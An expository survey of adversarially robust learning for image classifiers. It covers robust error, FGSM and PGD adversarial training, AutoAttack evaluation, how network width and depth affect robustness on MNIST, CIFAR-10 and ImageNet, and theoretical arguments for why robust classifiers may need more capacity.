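# How much model capacity and training data adversarially robust learning needs

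## Robust error, model capacity and sample complexity

Adversarially robust learning aims to train classifiers that stay correct when someone tampers with their input. Most of the work deals with images. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model misclassify it, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers working on spam filters and malware detection ran into the problem first. Szegedy and colleagues described it in deep neural networks in 2013.

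The usual remedy is adversarial training, which searches at each training step for the most damaging small change to every image and then fits the model to the changed images. It works better than most alternatives, but Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) reported in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that a network needs far more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unchanged images. Capacity is the range of functions a model can represent, and experimenters usually vary it by changing a network's width or number of parameters. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust learning also has a higher sample complexity, which is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error on new data.

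### Standard and robust error

Suppose that pairs (x, y) of an image and its correct label come from some fixed distribution, and let f be a classifier. Schmidt and colleagues define two kinds of error for it:

standard error = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ]

robust error = Pr[ f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The ℓ∞ norm ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget ε lets the adversary change every pixel at once, each by at most ε. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error. Since x itself lies within the budget, robust error can never be lower than standard error. A classifier that always answers "cat" has equal robust and standard error because no perturbation changes its output, but it is useless because it misclassifies every image that is not a cat.

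The definition keeps the label y fixed over the whole box of allowed images, which makes sense only while the budget is too small to change what the picture shows. As an extreme case, Mądry and colleagues note that an adversary who may move each pixel by more than half its range can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can tell the classes apart.

Most of the early evidence comes from three small datasets. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) contains greyscale handwritten digits, and *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton) contains colour photographs of ten kinds of object, from airplanes to trucks. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers; the counts below come from the catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine learning library.

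| Dataset | Values per image | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 = 784 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| SVHN | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 | 73,257, plus 531,131 extra | 26,032 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 | 50,000 | 10,000 |

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual perturbation budget is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.03, on CIFAR-10. The MNIST budget can be nearly ten times larger because almost every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank paper, and a person can still read the digit after a change of that size. SVHN is useful for studying the effect of training set size because it has over 600,000 training examples, including its extra images.

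### The linear case

For a linear classifier it is possible to work out the adversary's best move by hand. Such a classifier has a weight vector w and answers with the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ. Labels are +1 or −1, so the answer is right exactly when y⟨w, x⟩ > 0. After a perturbation δ the quantity becomes

y⟨w, x + δ⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ + y(w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …)

The adversary wants the second part as low as possible. No coordinate can contribute less than −ε|wᵢ|, and the choice δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ) reaches that value in every coordinate simultaneously. The classifier is therefore robust at (x, y) if and only if

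y⟨w, x⟩ > ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) = ε‖w‖₁

The left side is the margin on the clean input, and the right side is how much the attack can reduce that margin. Every feature with a non-zero weight increases the reduction.

Let x = (1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) be an input with label y = +1, one strong feature and six weak ones, and let ε = 0.4. The table compares three weight vectors. Its third column gives the score when the strong feature has the wrong sign, −1.

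| Weights | Score on x | Score if the strong feature misleads | ε‖w‖₁ | Worst score on x under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Six weak features only | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | −1.2 |
| All seven | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.8 | −0.6 |

The third classifier performs best on clean data because it has the largest margin and its weak features correct the prediction when the strong feature is wrong. It fails under attack because an adversary with a budget of 0.4 can shift every weak feature from 0.2 to −0.2, which indicates the wrong class. The strong feature only drops from 1 to 0.6.

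Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) turn this into a statistical model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The strong feature agrees with the label y with probability 0.95, for example. Each of d weak features is a normal random variable with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is small. At η = 0.2, one weak feature alone gets the label right about 58% of the time. The average of 225 weak features has the same mean but a standard deviation of 1/15, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and the average gets the label right more than 99% of the time. An adversary with ε = 2η = 0.4 can shift the mean to −0.2y, and the average is then right less than 1% of the time. The strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy with or without an adversary, for any ε below 1.

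They also prove that, in this model, any classifier that reaches 99% standard accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19% when ε is at least 2η.

The effect also occurs in real images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a linear classifier, logistic regression, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits attacked at ε = 0.25. They attribute the errors to the right side of the condition above. If n weights have average size m, the attack shifts the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

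### Min-max training, FGSM and PGD

Training a network needs something smoother than a count of mistakes, so practitioners use a loss L(θ, x, y), usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the network with parameters θ gives the correct label a low probability. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each example with the worst loss inside the budget:

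min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation finds the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the model. For a linear model, the inner problem has the exact solution derived above, but for a deep network it has no closed-form solution, and the loss as a function of δ has many local maxima.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed to pretend that the network is linear near x and to use the linear answer anyway. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single step in which each pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

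x_adv = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here Π is the projection back into the allowed box, which for the ℓ∞ norm is clipping. If a pixel has the value 100 on the 0 to 255 scale and ε is 8, it may range from 92 to 108. If a step of size 2 would take it from 107 to 109, the projection sets it to 108. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 from a random starting point in the box, then updated the network's weights on the perturbed images as in ordinary training. Each update requires seven gradients for the attack and one for the weights, so it takes about eight times as much computation as in standard training.

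Danskin's theorem justifies treating the perturbed image as fixed while the weights change, provided the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues showed that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

Random noise cannot replace the inner maximum in adversarial training. In high dimensions it mostly cancels out, because its expected dot product with any fixed weight vector is zero. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network trained with random changes of ±ε to each pixel misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on FGSM examples.

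### Why the attack matters to the measurement

An input counts toward robust error if any x′ in the box is misclassified. An attack searches only part of the box. Finding a misclassified x′ proves that the input counts as an error, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Published robust accuracies are therefore almost always upper bounds on true robust accuracy, and weaker attacks give looser bounds.

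The measured accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network depended on the attack used to test it. The same network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. PGD runs from 100,000 random starting points around an image ended at very similar losses, which gave the researchers some reason to think that PGD was close to the limit, at least for attacks that use gradients. But those runs tested only one kind of search with one loss function, so other methods might still do better.

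Three years later other methods did. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that doesn't change when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that causes a mistake. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients.

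The ensemble uses different attacks because a single attack can fail badly. When a network is extremely confident, the cross-entropy gradient can round to exactly zero, and PGD then has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein found this in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, which had 79.67% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack but 40.22% against the full ensemble. Dividing the model's outputs by a constant restored much of the missing gradient without changing any of its decisions.

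Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic predictions. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. The Mądry model for CIFAR-10 dropped only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. It has nonetheless become the common standard. The public leaderboard RobustBench, which covered more than 120 defended models by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known estimate.

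An attack gives an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and a mathematical proof can give a lower bound. For one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's collection, the verified lower bound is 93.32% and AutoAttack gives 93.96%, so the true value lies between the two. As of 2020, models with such proofs were well behind adversarially trained models in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the larger perturbation budgets.

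### Three sources of robust error

A network can do badly under attack for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on which one is at work. Write R(f) for the robust error of f on new data. Let f* be the best function that the model class contains, g the function in the class that does best under attack on the training set, and h the function that training actually returned. Then

R(h) = R(f*) + [R(h) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R(f*)]

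The first term is the lowest robust error any model in the class can achieve. More capacity lowers it, since a larger class contains every model in the smaller one and others. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a shallow linear model cannot stay constant around each training point while giving different points different labels, but a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can.

However, more capacity and data cannot always eliminate robust error. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time and the weak ones are useless under attack, so the best robust classifier has 5% robust error even with unlimited capacity and data. It is less clear whether photographs also impose a minimum error. People easily recognise objects despite small perturbations, which suggests that a robust and accurate classifier exists. But Tsipras and colleagues note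 that models sometimes beat people on benchmarks, and may do so by using the brittle features that a robust model has to give up.

The term R(h) − R(g) is the error that arises when training fails to find g. The theorem guarantees that a network can represent a robust function, but not that gradient descent will find it. A weak inner attack can also cause training to fail. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained with FGSM at large ε fit the particular examples FGSM produced and had no robustness to PGD. The term also covers cases in which a robust classifier exists and the data suffice to identify it, but no efficient algorithm can compute it.

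The remaining term, R(g) − R(f*), is the error from learning on a finite sample. It arises because the function that does best on the training images is not the best one for new images. More data shrinks this term, but more capacity does not directly help. In classical theory more capacity increases it, because a richer class contains more functions that fit the training set but are wrong on new images.

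Experimenters cannot observe f* or g, so they measure robust accuracy on the training and test sets. If robust training accuracy stays low, the model class is too small or training has failed to find a robust model in it. The robust generalization gap is robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy, and a large gap points to a shortage of data. On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that had almost perfect robust accuracy on the training set but 47% on the test set, a gap of about 50 points.

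The correspondence is rough. Large networks can often fit the same training images in many ways, and which solution training settles on affects the test result, so the gap depends on the algorithm as well as the number of images. Low training accuracy is ambiguous too. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving every image the same label, although they could learn the clean task. A wider network fixed this, but wider networks can represent more functions and are usually easier to train, and training accuracy alone does not show which of the two made the difference.

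## Experiments on network width, 2016 to 2017

### One-step training on ImageNet

Until 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied it to ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and tested whether larger networks become more robust. The experiments used Inception v3, a convolutional network. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small weight patterns, called filters, across its input, and the number of filters is the layer's width.

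They multiplied the number of filters in every layer by a factor ρ between 0.5 and 2. The number of weights in a layer is proportional to its number of filters times the number in the previous layer, so doubling ρ makes the network about four times as large, and the full range covers roughly a sixteenfold difference in parameters. At each value of ρ, they trained one network normally and another adversarially.

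For adversarial training, Kurakin and colleagues left 16 of the 32 images in each batch unchanged and attacked the other 16 with a single gradient step towards the class that the network rated least likely. They avoided plain FGSM because it computes its step from the correct label, and the step is so predictable that a network can learn to recover the label from it. They call this effect label leaking. One network trained on FGSM classified 88.7% of FGSM images correctly at ε = 8 (on the 0 to 255 scale) but only 76.6% of clean images.

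Clean accuracy rose with network width, so "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" measures robustness as accuracy on attacked images divided by accuracy on clean ones. A ratio of 1 means the attack does no damage. With adversarial training, the ratio kept rising with width up to the largest networks that could be trained, and at double width it came close to 1 against one-step attacks. Without adversarial training, it peaked at an intermediate width. The paper suggests that the largest networks trained this way might be overfitting in some respect.

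Making the adversarially trained network deeper by two Inception blocks also raised its accuracy at ε = 2 from 73.5% to 75.4% and its clean accuracy from 77.6% to 78.1%.

However, nearly all of this robustness was to one-step attacks. When the attack took several small steps towards the least likely class, the adversarially trained network got 7.5% of images right at ε = 4 and 1.5% at ε = 16, compared with 5.5% and 0.7% for the normally trained network. Wider networks generally did better against iterative attacks too, but none came close to a ratio of 1. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples. This took a lot of computation, lowered clean accuracy and gave no robustness, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. So their experiment shows that width helps a network fit the attack it trains on, but it gives little evidence about robustness to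 stronger attacks.

### Multi-step training on MNIST

A year later Mądry and colleagues managed to train against a multi-step attack, though on much smaller images. They expected capacity to matter because a robust classifier has to keep a whole box around each image on the correct side of its decision boundary, which can require a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves.

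"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) tested convolutional networks of increasing width on MNIST, with ε = 0.3. The smallest had a layer with 2 filters, a layer with 4 filters and a fully connected layer with 64 units. The paper doubled all three numbers repeatedly, up to 16 times the original width. The widest network, with 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 units, had the same architecture as the paper's best MNIST model, which kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack run against it.

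Under PGD training, the smallest of these networks might end up giving every image the same label because doing so can give a lower min-max loss than classifying only some images robustly. A network that assigns probability 0.1 to each of the ten digits for every image has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, and no attack can raise it. Suppose a small network classifies unperturbed digits well but withstands the attack on only 60% of them. If its loss under attack is 0.1 on those images and 6 on the others, its average loss is 2.46. Minimising the worst-case loss then favours the constant answer, although it is right on only about a tenth of the images.

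The min-max loss fell steadily as the networks grew. The weights of the robust MNIST network may help explain how width helped. Mądry and colleagues found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it did little more than set every pixel below some threshold to zero. Small changes to pixels well below the threshold therefore had no effect.

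The network thus needed far fewer filters in its first layer than it had, which suggests that width helped partly by making a robust solution easier to find. But the smallest network had only two filters in that layer, too few for three thresholds. The researchers also tried building these features into networks by hand instead of using adversarial training, but PGD fooled the resulting models on every test image.

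### Training loss and test robustness on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared two residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. The narrow one had 16, 32 and 64 filters in its three groups of layers. The wide one had ten times as many filters, and so roughly a hundred times as many weights. They trained both networks in three ways, with ε = 8 for the attacks. Each cell in the table below gives the narrow network's result, then the wide network's. The last column is the cross-entropy loss on the training examples, which are attacked images for FGSM and PGD training.

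| Training | Clean test accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.7% → 95.2% | 27.5% → 32.7% | 0.8% → 3.5% | 0.00357 → 0.00371 |
| FGSM | 87.4% → 90.3% | 90.9% → 95.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0115 → 0.00557 |
| PGD | 79.4% → 87.3% | 51.7% → 56.1% | 43.7% → 45.8% | 1.11 → 0.0218 |

FGSM training left both the narrow and the wide network unable to classify a single PGD image correctly. Both were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, which is the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues had seen on ImageNet. The wide network had about half the narrow one's loss on the FGSM examples but did no better against PGD, so the extra capacity did not compensate for the weak attack used in training.

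With PGD training, widening the network cut the training loss by a factor of about fifty, from 1.11 to 0.0218, but raised PGD accuracy on the test set by only 2.1 percentage points. These losses mean that the narrow network typically gave the correct label a probability of about 33% on attacked training images (e^−1.11 ≈ 0.33), and the wide network about 98%.

The loss also limits how many training images the wide network could have misclassified. A network that misclassifies an image gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least ln 2, or 0.693. The average loss was 0.0218, so the network's accuracy on training images under the 7-step attack used in training was at least 1 − 0.0218/0.693, or about 97%. Its accuracy on test images under the same attack was 50.0%.

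The narrow network had trouble fitting its training data, and making it ten times wider almost entirely removed that trouble. The wider network still generalised poorly to new images, a gap that Schmidt and colleagues later measured directly. Mądry and colleagues expected larger networks to improve on the 46% result. Their loss figures give some reason to doubt this, because the wider network had almost no training loss left to reduce. A still wider network could improve test robustness only by fitting the training images in a way that generalises better. Later record-holding classifiers are much larger, though they also trained on more data.

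The gain of 2.1 points is probably not due to the choice of test images, because with 10,000 images each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point. But the table gives only one accuracy for each network, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

The extra width raised clean accuracy more, by 7.9 points. The share of correctly classified images that withstood the PGD attack (PGD accuracy divided by clean accuracy) was 55% for the narrow network and 52% for the wide one. The wide network was more robust overall only because it classified more clean images correctly.

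### Transferred attacks

Attackers often can't see the target network's weights, but they can train a similar network, attack that one and use the resulting images on the target. These transfer attacks work because networks trained on the same data tend to make related mistakes. Mądry and colleagues reported that transfer attacks work less well as capacity grows. On MNIST, they compared the gradients of pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that the gradients became less alike as the networks got larger.

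On CIFAR-10, a narrow PGD-trained network had 57.7% accuracy on images made to fool another narrow PGD-trained network. With a pair of wide PGD-trained networks, accuracy was 6.5 points higher, at 64.2%, but the wide network was also 7.9 points more accurate on clean images. Both networks kept about 73% of their clean accuracy, so the extra width did little or nothing to make the transferred attack less effective.

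Among normally trained networks, the effect of width went the other way. Accuracy under PGD attacks transferred from one network to another was 6.6% when both networks were narrow and 0.0% when both were wide. The training method mattered much more than width. The wide PGD-trained network had 86.4% accuracy on images made to fool a normally trained narrow network, barely below its 87.3% on clean images.

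### Size without adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues also claimed that capacity helps without adversarial training, at least against one-step attacks. In the table above, making a normally trained network ten times wider raised its FGSM accuracy from 27.5% to 32.7% and its PGD accuracy from 0.8% to 3.5%. Kurakin and colleagues had found that robustness peaked at an intermediate size in normally trained networks. The two experiments used different datasets and measures of robustness, so they do not contradict each other directly, but they suggest different network sizes for anyone who wants robustness without adversarial training.

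Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, argued that the benefit of width was mostly an artefact of the attacks. They trained networks with four convolutional and three fully connected layers on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, and varied the number of filters. They measured the share of correctly classified clean images that the network still classified correctly under attack. This share rose clearly with width for FGSM and PGD, but not for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes a mistake and does not rely on the gradient of the training loss.

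They also measured the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image, and its typical size shrank as the networks got wider. Tiny gradients can make gradient attacks less effective. Similarly, the first version of the paper by Mądry and colleagues reports that networks trained normally for much longer than good test accuracy required did much better under attack. Long training makes a network more confident, so this could be the same failure that Croce and Hein later found in an overconfident defended model.

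Small gradients are not a complete explanation, though. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient value, so shrinking the gradient doesn't affect them until the values round to zero or become too noisy. The Carlini-Wagner attack that Sun and colleagues used also measures changes in the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Because it differs from the other attacks in both its norm and its loss function, the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

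Rakin, He and Fan (2018) give more evidence that size alone does not make networks robust. In *Parametric Noise Injection*, which proposes a defence that adds trainable noise to a network's weights, they attacked seven undefended residual networks on CIFAR-10 as a baseline. The networks had 0.27 million to 4.3 million parameters, and all seven had 0.0% accuracy under 7-step PGD. Under FGSM, accuracy rose from 14.1% to 24.2% when they increased the depth from 20 to 56 layers, but stayed at about 14% when they made the 20-layer network four times as wide. Testing only with FGSM might therefore have suggested that depth gives some protection.

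In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) examined whether the number of parameters predicts robustness across different designs of networks that label every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. The finding that the smallest networks are the most vulnerable worried them because it would make small networks for embedded devices a safety risk. They scored each network by how well its predicted regions overlapped the true ones, and divided its score on attacked images by its score on clean images.

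Two of the networks were very small: E-Net, at 1.5 megabytes (about 0.4 million parameters), and ICNet, at 30.1 megabytes. The largest, Dilated-Net, was 512.6 megabytes (about 128 million parameters). On street scenes, attacks damaged all three to a similar degree. Dilated-Net was more robust than the small networks only against one-step attacks with ε of at least 4, which Arnab and colleagues considered large enough to be visible. Neither the largest network nor the most accurate one was the most robust. Adding an extra module to Dilated-Net raised its accuracy on clean images but slightly lowered its robustness.

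This comparison shows that parameter count is a poor way to rank networks of different design. It doesn't show that widening a particular design is useless, because the networks differ in much more than size. For example, both small networks rely heavily on residual connections, and networks with residual backbones tended to be more robust than the others in the same study. None of the networks was adversarially trained, so the result doesn't affect the PGD-trained comparison on CIFAR-10.

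### Width against depth under adversarial training

Later experiments with adversarial training tested width and depth separately, and eventually tested where in the network the parameters were. In the simplest comparison of width and depth, Rakin and colleagues took a 20-layer residual network, either added layers or multiplied the width, and trained each version adversarially on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

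| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Under 7-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers | 0.27 | 83.8% | 39.1% |
| 32 layers | 0.46 | 85.6% | 42.1% |
| 44 layers | 0.66 | 85.9% | 40.8% |
| 56 layers | 0.85 | 86.5% | 40.1% |
| 20 layers, 1.5 times as wide | 0.61 | 85.8% | 42.0% |
| 20 layers, 2 times as wide | 1.07 | 86.3% | 43.1% |
| 20 layers, 4 times as wide | 4.29 | 87.5% | 46.1% |

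Clean accuracy rose with both depth and width. Robust accuracy rose with width throughout, but with depth it peaked at 32 layers and then fell. The deeper networks differed by only one or two points, which may partly reflect chance in training. Width had a larger effect, with each doubling adding three or four points while making the network about four times as large.

These networks are small, and the results change at the sizes that later became standard. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) noted in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* that a network classifies an image robustly only if it classifies the clean image correctly and no allowed perturbation changes its answer. They used the term perturbation stability for the share of images that meet the second condition, whether or not the answer is correct.

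They trained WideResNet-34 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that has a separate penalty for unstable answers. In general form, the loss for an image is

L(clean image) + λ · max[ L(attacked image) − L(clean image) ]

At λ = 1 the clean terms cancel and this becomes the min-max loss of Mądry and colleagues. A larger λ puts more weight on stability. TRADES measures the change between clean and attacked outputs slightly differently, and its developers recommend λ = 6.

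At a fixed λ, wider networks had higher clean accuracy, but stability fell with every increase in width. The two effects nearly cancelled, and a network with width multiplier 5 was slightly more robust than one with multiplier 10. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop in stability to the local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the loss can change inside the perturbation box. The penalty can't exceed ε times this constant. They prove that the constant tends to grow with width, using a theory of very wide networks that treats them as nearly linear around their starting weights.

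The drop from 55% to 52% in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results fits this account, although the comparison covers only two networks and uses a different loss. The collapsed MNIST networks had perfect stability, and a network must lose some of that stability to learn to distinguish images, so low stability isn't always a bad sign.

Experiments had not compared wide and narrow networks on equal terms, because researchers often tuned λ on a small network and reused it on a wide one. According to Wu and colleagues, the wide network needs a larger λ to reach its potential. They proposed a method that raises λ automatically with width, to avoid a compute-intensive search on the large network. A comparison at one fixed setting, like most of those from 2016 to 2018, can therefore understate the benefit of width.

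Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, asked where extra capacity should go. The standard WideResNet-34-10 has three stages of five residual blocks each, and later stages have smaller but more numerous feature maps. They tried 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 blocks in each stage and adversarially trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10.

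The total number of parameters was a poor predictor of robustness. Some networks with over 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million, and robust accuracy varied by about six points among networks of about 20 million parameters. The best network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third. It reached about 54% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with 22 million parameters, half as many as the standard design, which ranked 45th of the 125 designs.

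Removing blocks from the first or second stage alone reduced robustness, while removing them from the last stage alone increased it. Changes in width had much the same effect. Cutting the last stage's width multiplier from 10 to 4 also gave about 54%, with 17 million parameters. Cutting it to 2 made the network less robust, so the last stage still needs some capacity.

Huang and colleagues chose the best of 125 networks by their accuracy on the test set, which biases the winner's measured accuracy upward. All five of the best networks had only one or three blocks in the last stage, so this general pattern is more reliable than the exact ranking. They measured robustness in this search only with PGD, and a stronger attack such as AutoAttack might reorder networks with similar scores.

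Their theoretical explanation is weaker than their experiments. They show that for a network with random normal weights, the expected Lipschitz constant is at most the product, over all layers, of (√h + √h′)·σ, where h and h′ are the widths of neighbouring layers and σ is the standard deviation of the weights. If every layer has the same width and σ stays fixed, doubling the width multiplies each factor by √2, so the bound for ten layers grows 32-fold. But initial weights usually have a standard deviation proportional to 1/√h, in which case the factors don't depend on width. The bound also applies only to random weights, and training changes them. It is therefore a possible reason why width might reduce stability, but not evidence that it does so in a trained network.

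The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested networks of different sizes. Rakin and colleagues found that additional width still brought clear gains in networks of up to 4 million parameters. Huang and colleagues found that in networks several times larger, the distribution of parameters between stages mattered more than their number.

*RobArch* (2023), a later study of the four-stage ResNet-50, similarly found that robustness improved when each stage was deeper than the one before, except for a much shallower last stage. It also varied width and other settings one at a time, then combined the best value of each. The combined network was less robust, so the best setting for one part of a network depends on the others.

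## Why a robust classifier can need more parameters

Wider networks are easier to train, so an experiment in which width helps can't show whether robustness itself requires the extra parameters. Theorists separate these two effects by asking how large the best classifier for a task must be, regardless of how it is found. Mądry and colleagues illustrate their case for extra capacity with a drawing in which a straight line separates two groups of points in a plane. An ℓ∞ adversary can move each point anywhere within a square around it, and the line cuts through several of these squares, so a robust boundary has to bend.

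A small example shows why the bending can need more parameters. Put four points at horizontal positions 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with heights 0.52, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.48. The higher two are labelled +1 and the lower two −1, so a horizontal line at height 0.5 classifies them all correctly. With ε = 0.05 the boxes around the points don't overlap, so a robust classifier exists. But every box crosses the line at height 0.5, so a robust classifier must output +1, −1, +1, −1 in turn along that line.

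A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. In a network with one hidden layer of these units, the output along any straight line consists of straight pieces. Each unit adds at most one kink, so k units give at most k + 1 pieces, and each piece changes sign at most once. To classify m alternating points, the output must change sign m − 1 times, so the network needs at least m − 2 hidden units. For 50 points that is 48 units, while the non-robust classifier needs none.

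However, a different kind of classifier may represent a complicated-looking boundary with little capacity. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) places two classes on a grid in a chessboard pattern. Its robust classifier rounds a point to the nearest grid position and checks whether the sum of the coordinates is even or odd. These rounding classifiers have a boundary with many corners, but their VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way, is one lower than that of straight lines. Whether robustness needs more capacity therefore depends on the kind of classifier used.

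### Rounding away the attack

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs tasks in which every simple classifier is vulnerable but a more complex one is robust. The paper assumes that a robust classifier exists and does not address how much data or computation a learner would need to find it.

In the first construction, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each coordinate of the input equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49, independently of the others. One coordinate is barely better than a coin flip, but a majority vote over 10,000 of them is right about 97.7% of the time. The votes for the correct label exceed the votes against it by 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100. (That is 0.02 per coordinate. The paper gives 0.01, apparently a slip.)

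An adversary with ε = 0.5 can lower this total by 5,000. Using fewer coordinates limits how much the adversary can change the total, but it also reduces accuracy. A vote over k coordinates stays correct under the attack only if more than three quarters of them agree with the label.

| Coordinates in the vote | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 5 | 51.9% | 20.0% |
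| 101 | about 58% | below 0.001% |
| 10,000 | about 97.7% | practically 0% |

Nakkiran proves that no choice of weights rescues the linear classifier, because its robust error stays above a fixed constant however many coordinates there are. For classifiers that give each coordinate a weight of 0 or 1, the paper also proves a trade-off:

robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1

where γ is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. As the standard error approaches zero, the robust error has to approach one.

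Rounding solves the problem completely. If the classifier first rounds each coordinate to −1 or +1, whichever is nearer, it undoes every change smaller than 1, and its accuracy is 97.7% with or without the attack. Rounding is not a linear operation, but a small network can do it. For ε = 0.5, two ReLU units per coordinate are enough:

max(0, 2x + 1) − max(0, 2x − 1) − 1

This equals +1 for every x from 0.5 upwards and −1 for every x from −0.5 downwards. The robust network needs 20,000 of these units for 10,000 coordinates, which is more capacity than a linear classifier has but not a prohibitive amount. The thresholds in the first layer of Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network did much the same job. (Binary coordinates also change how much data robust learning needs, which is a separate matter.)

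Nakkiran's construction resembles the model of Tsipras and colleagues. In their model, a small shift makes the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other, so every classifier faces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In Nakkiran's construction, the two possible values are much further apart than the adversary can move them, and only the linear classifiers face a trade-off.

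### A shortcut that the adversary can erase

Preprocessing by rounding adds little complexity, but Nakkiran's second construction shows that a robust classifier must sometimes be much more complex than a standard one. Let z be a random string of n zeros and ones, and let g be a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every such string. The label is g(z), and the input consists of the number ε·g(z) followed by z.

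A classifier that reads only the first number is always right on unperturbed inputs, but an adversary with budget ε can set that number to zero whatever the label is. A robust classifier therefore has to compute g(z) from z, whose bits it can recover after a small perturbation by rounding.

Nakkiran chooses g to be hard on average, meaning that any algorithm running in less than exponential time gets g wrong on nearly half of the strings. A function picked at random almost certainly has this property, because no description of it is much shorter than a list of its values. The list has about a million entries for n = 20 and about 10³⁰ for n = 100. A classifier can be robust by looking z up in this list, but it is then exponentially larger than the classifier that reads one number.

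The revealing number is easy to spot in this version. In the formal version, each coordinate on its own is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so none stands out. The label is encoded in the differences between pairs of coordinates, which the adversary can also erase.

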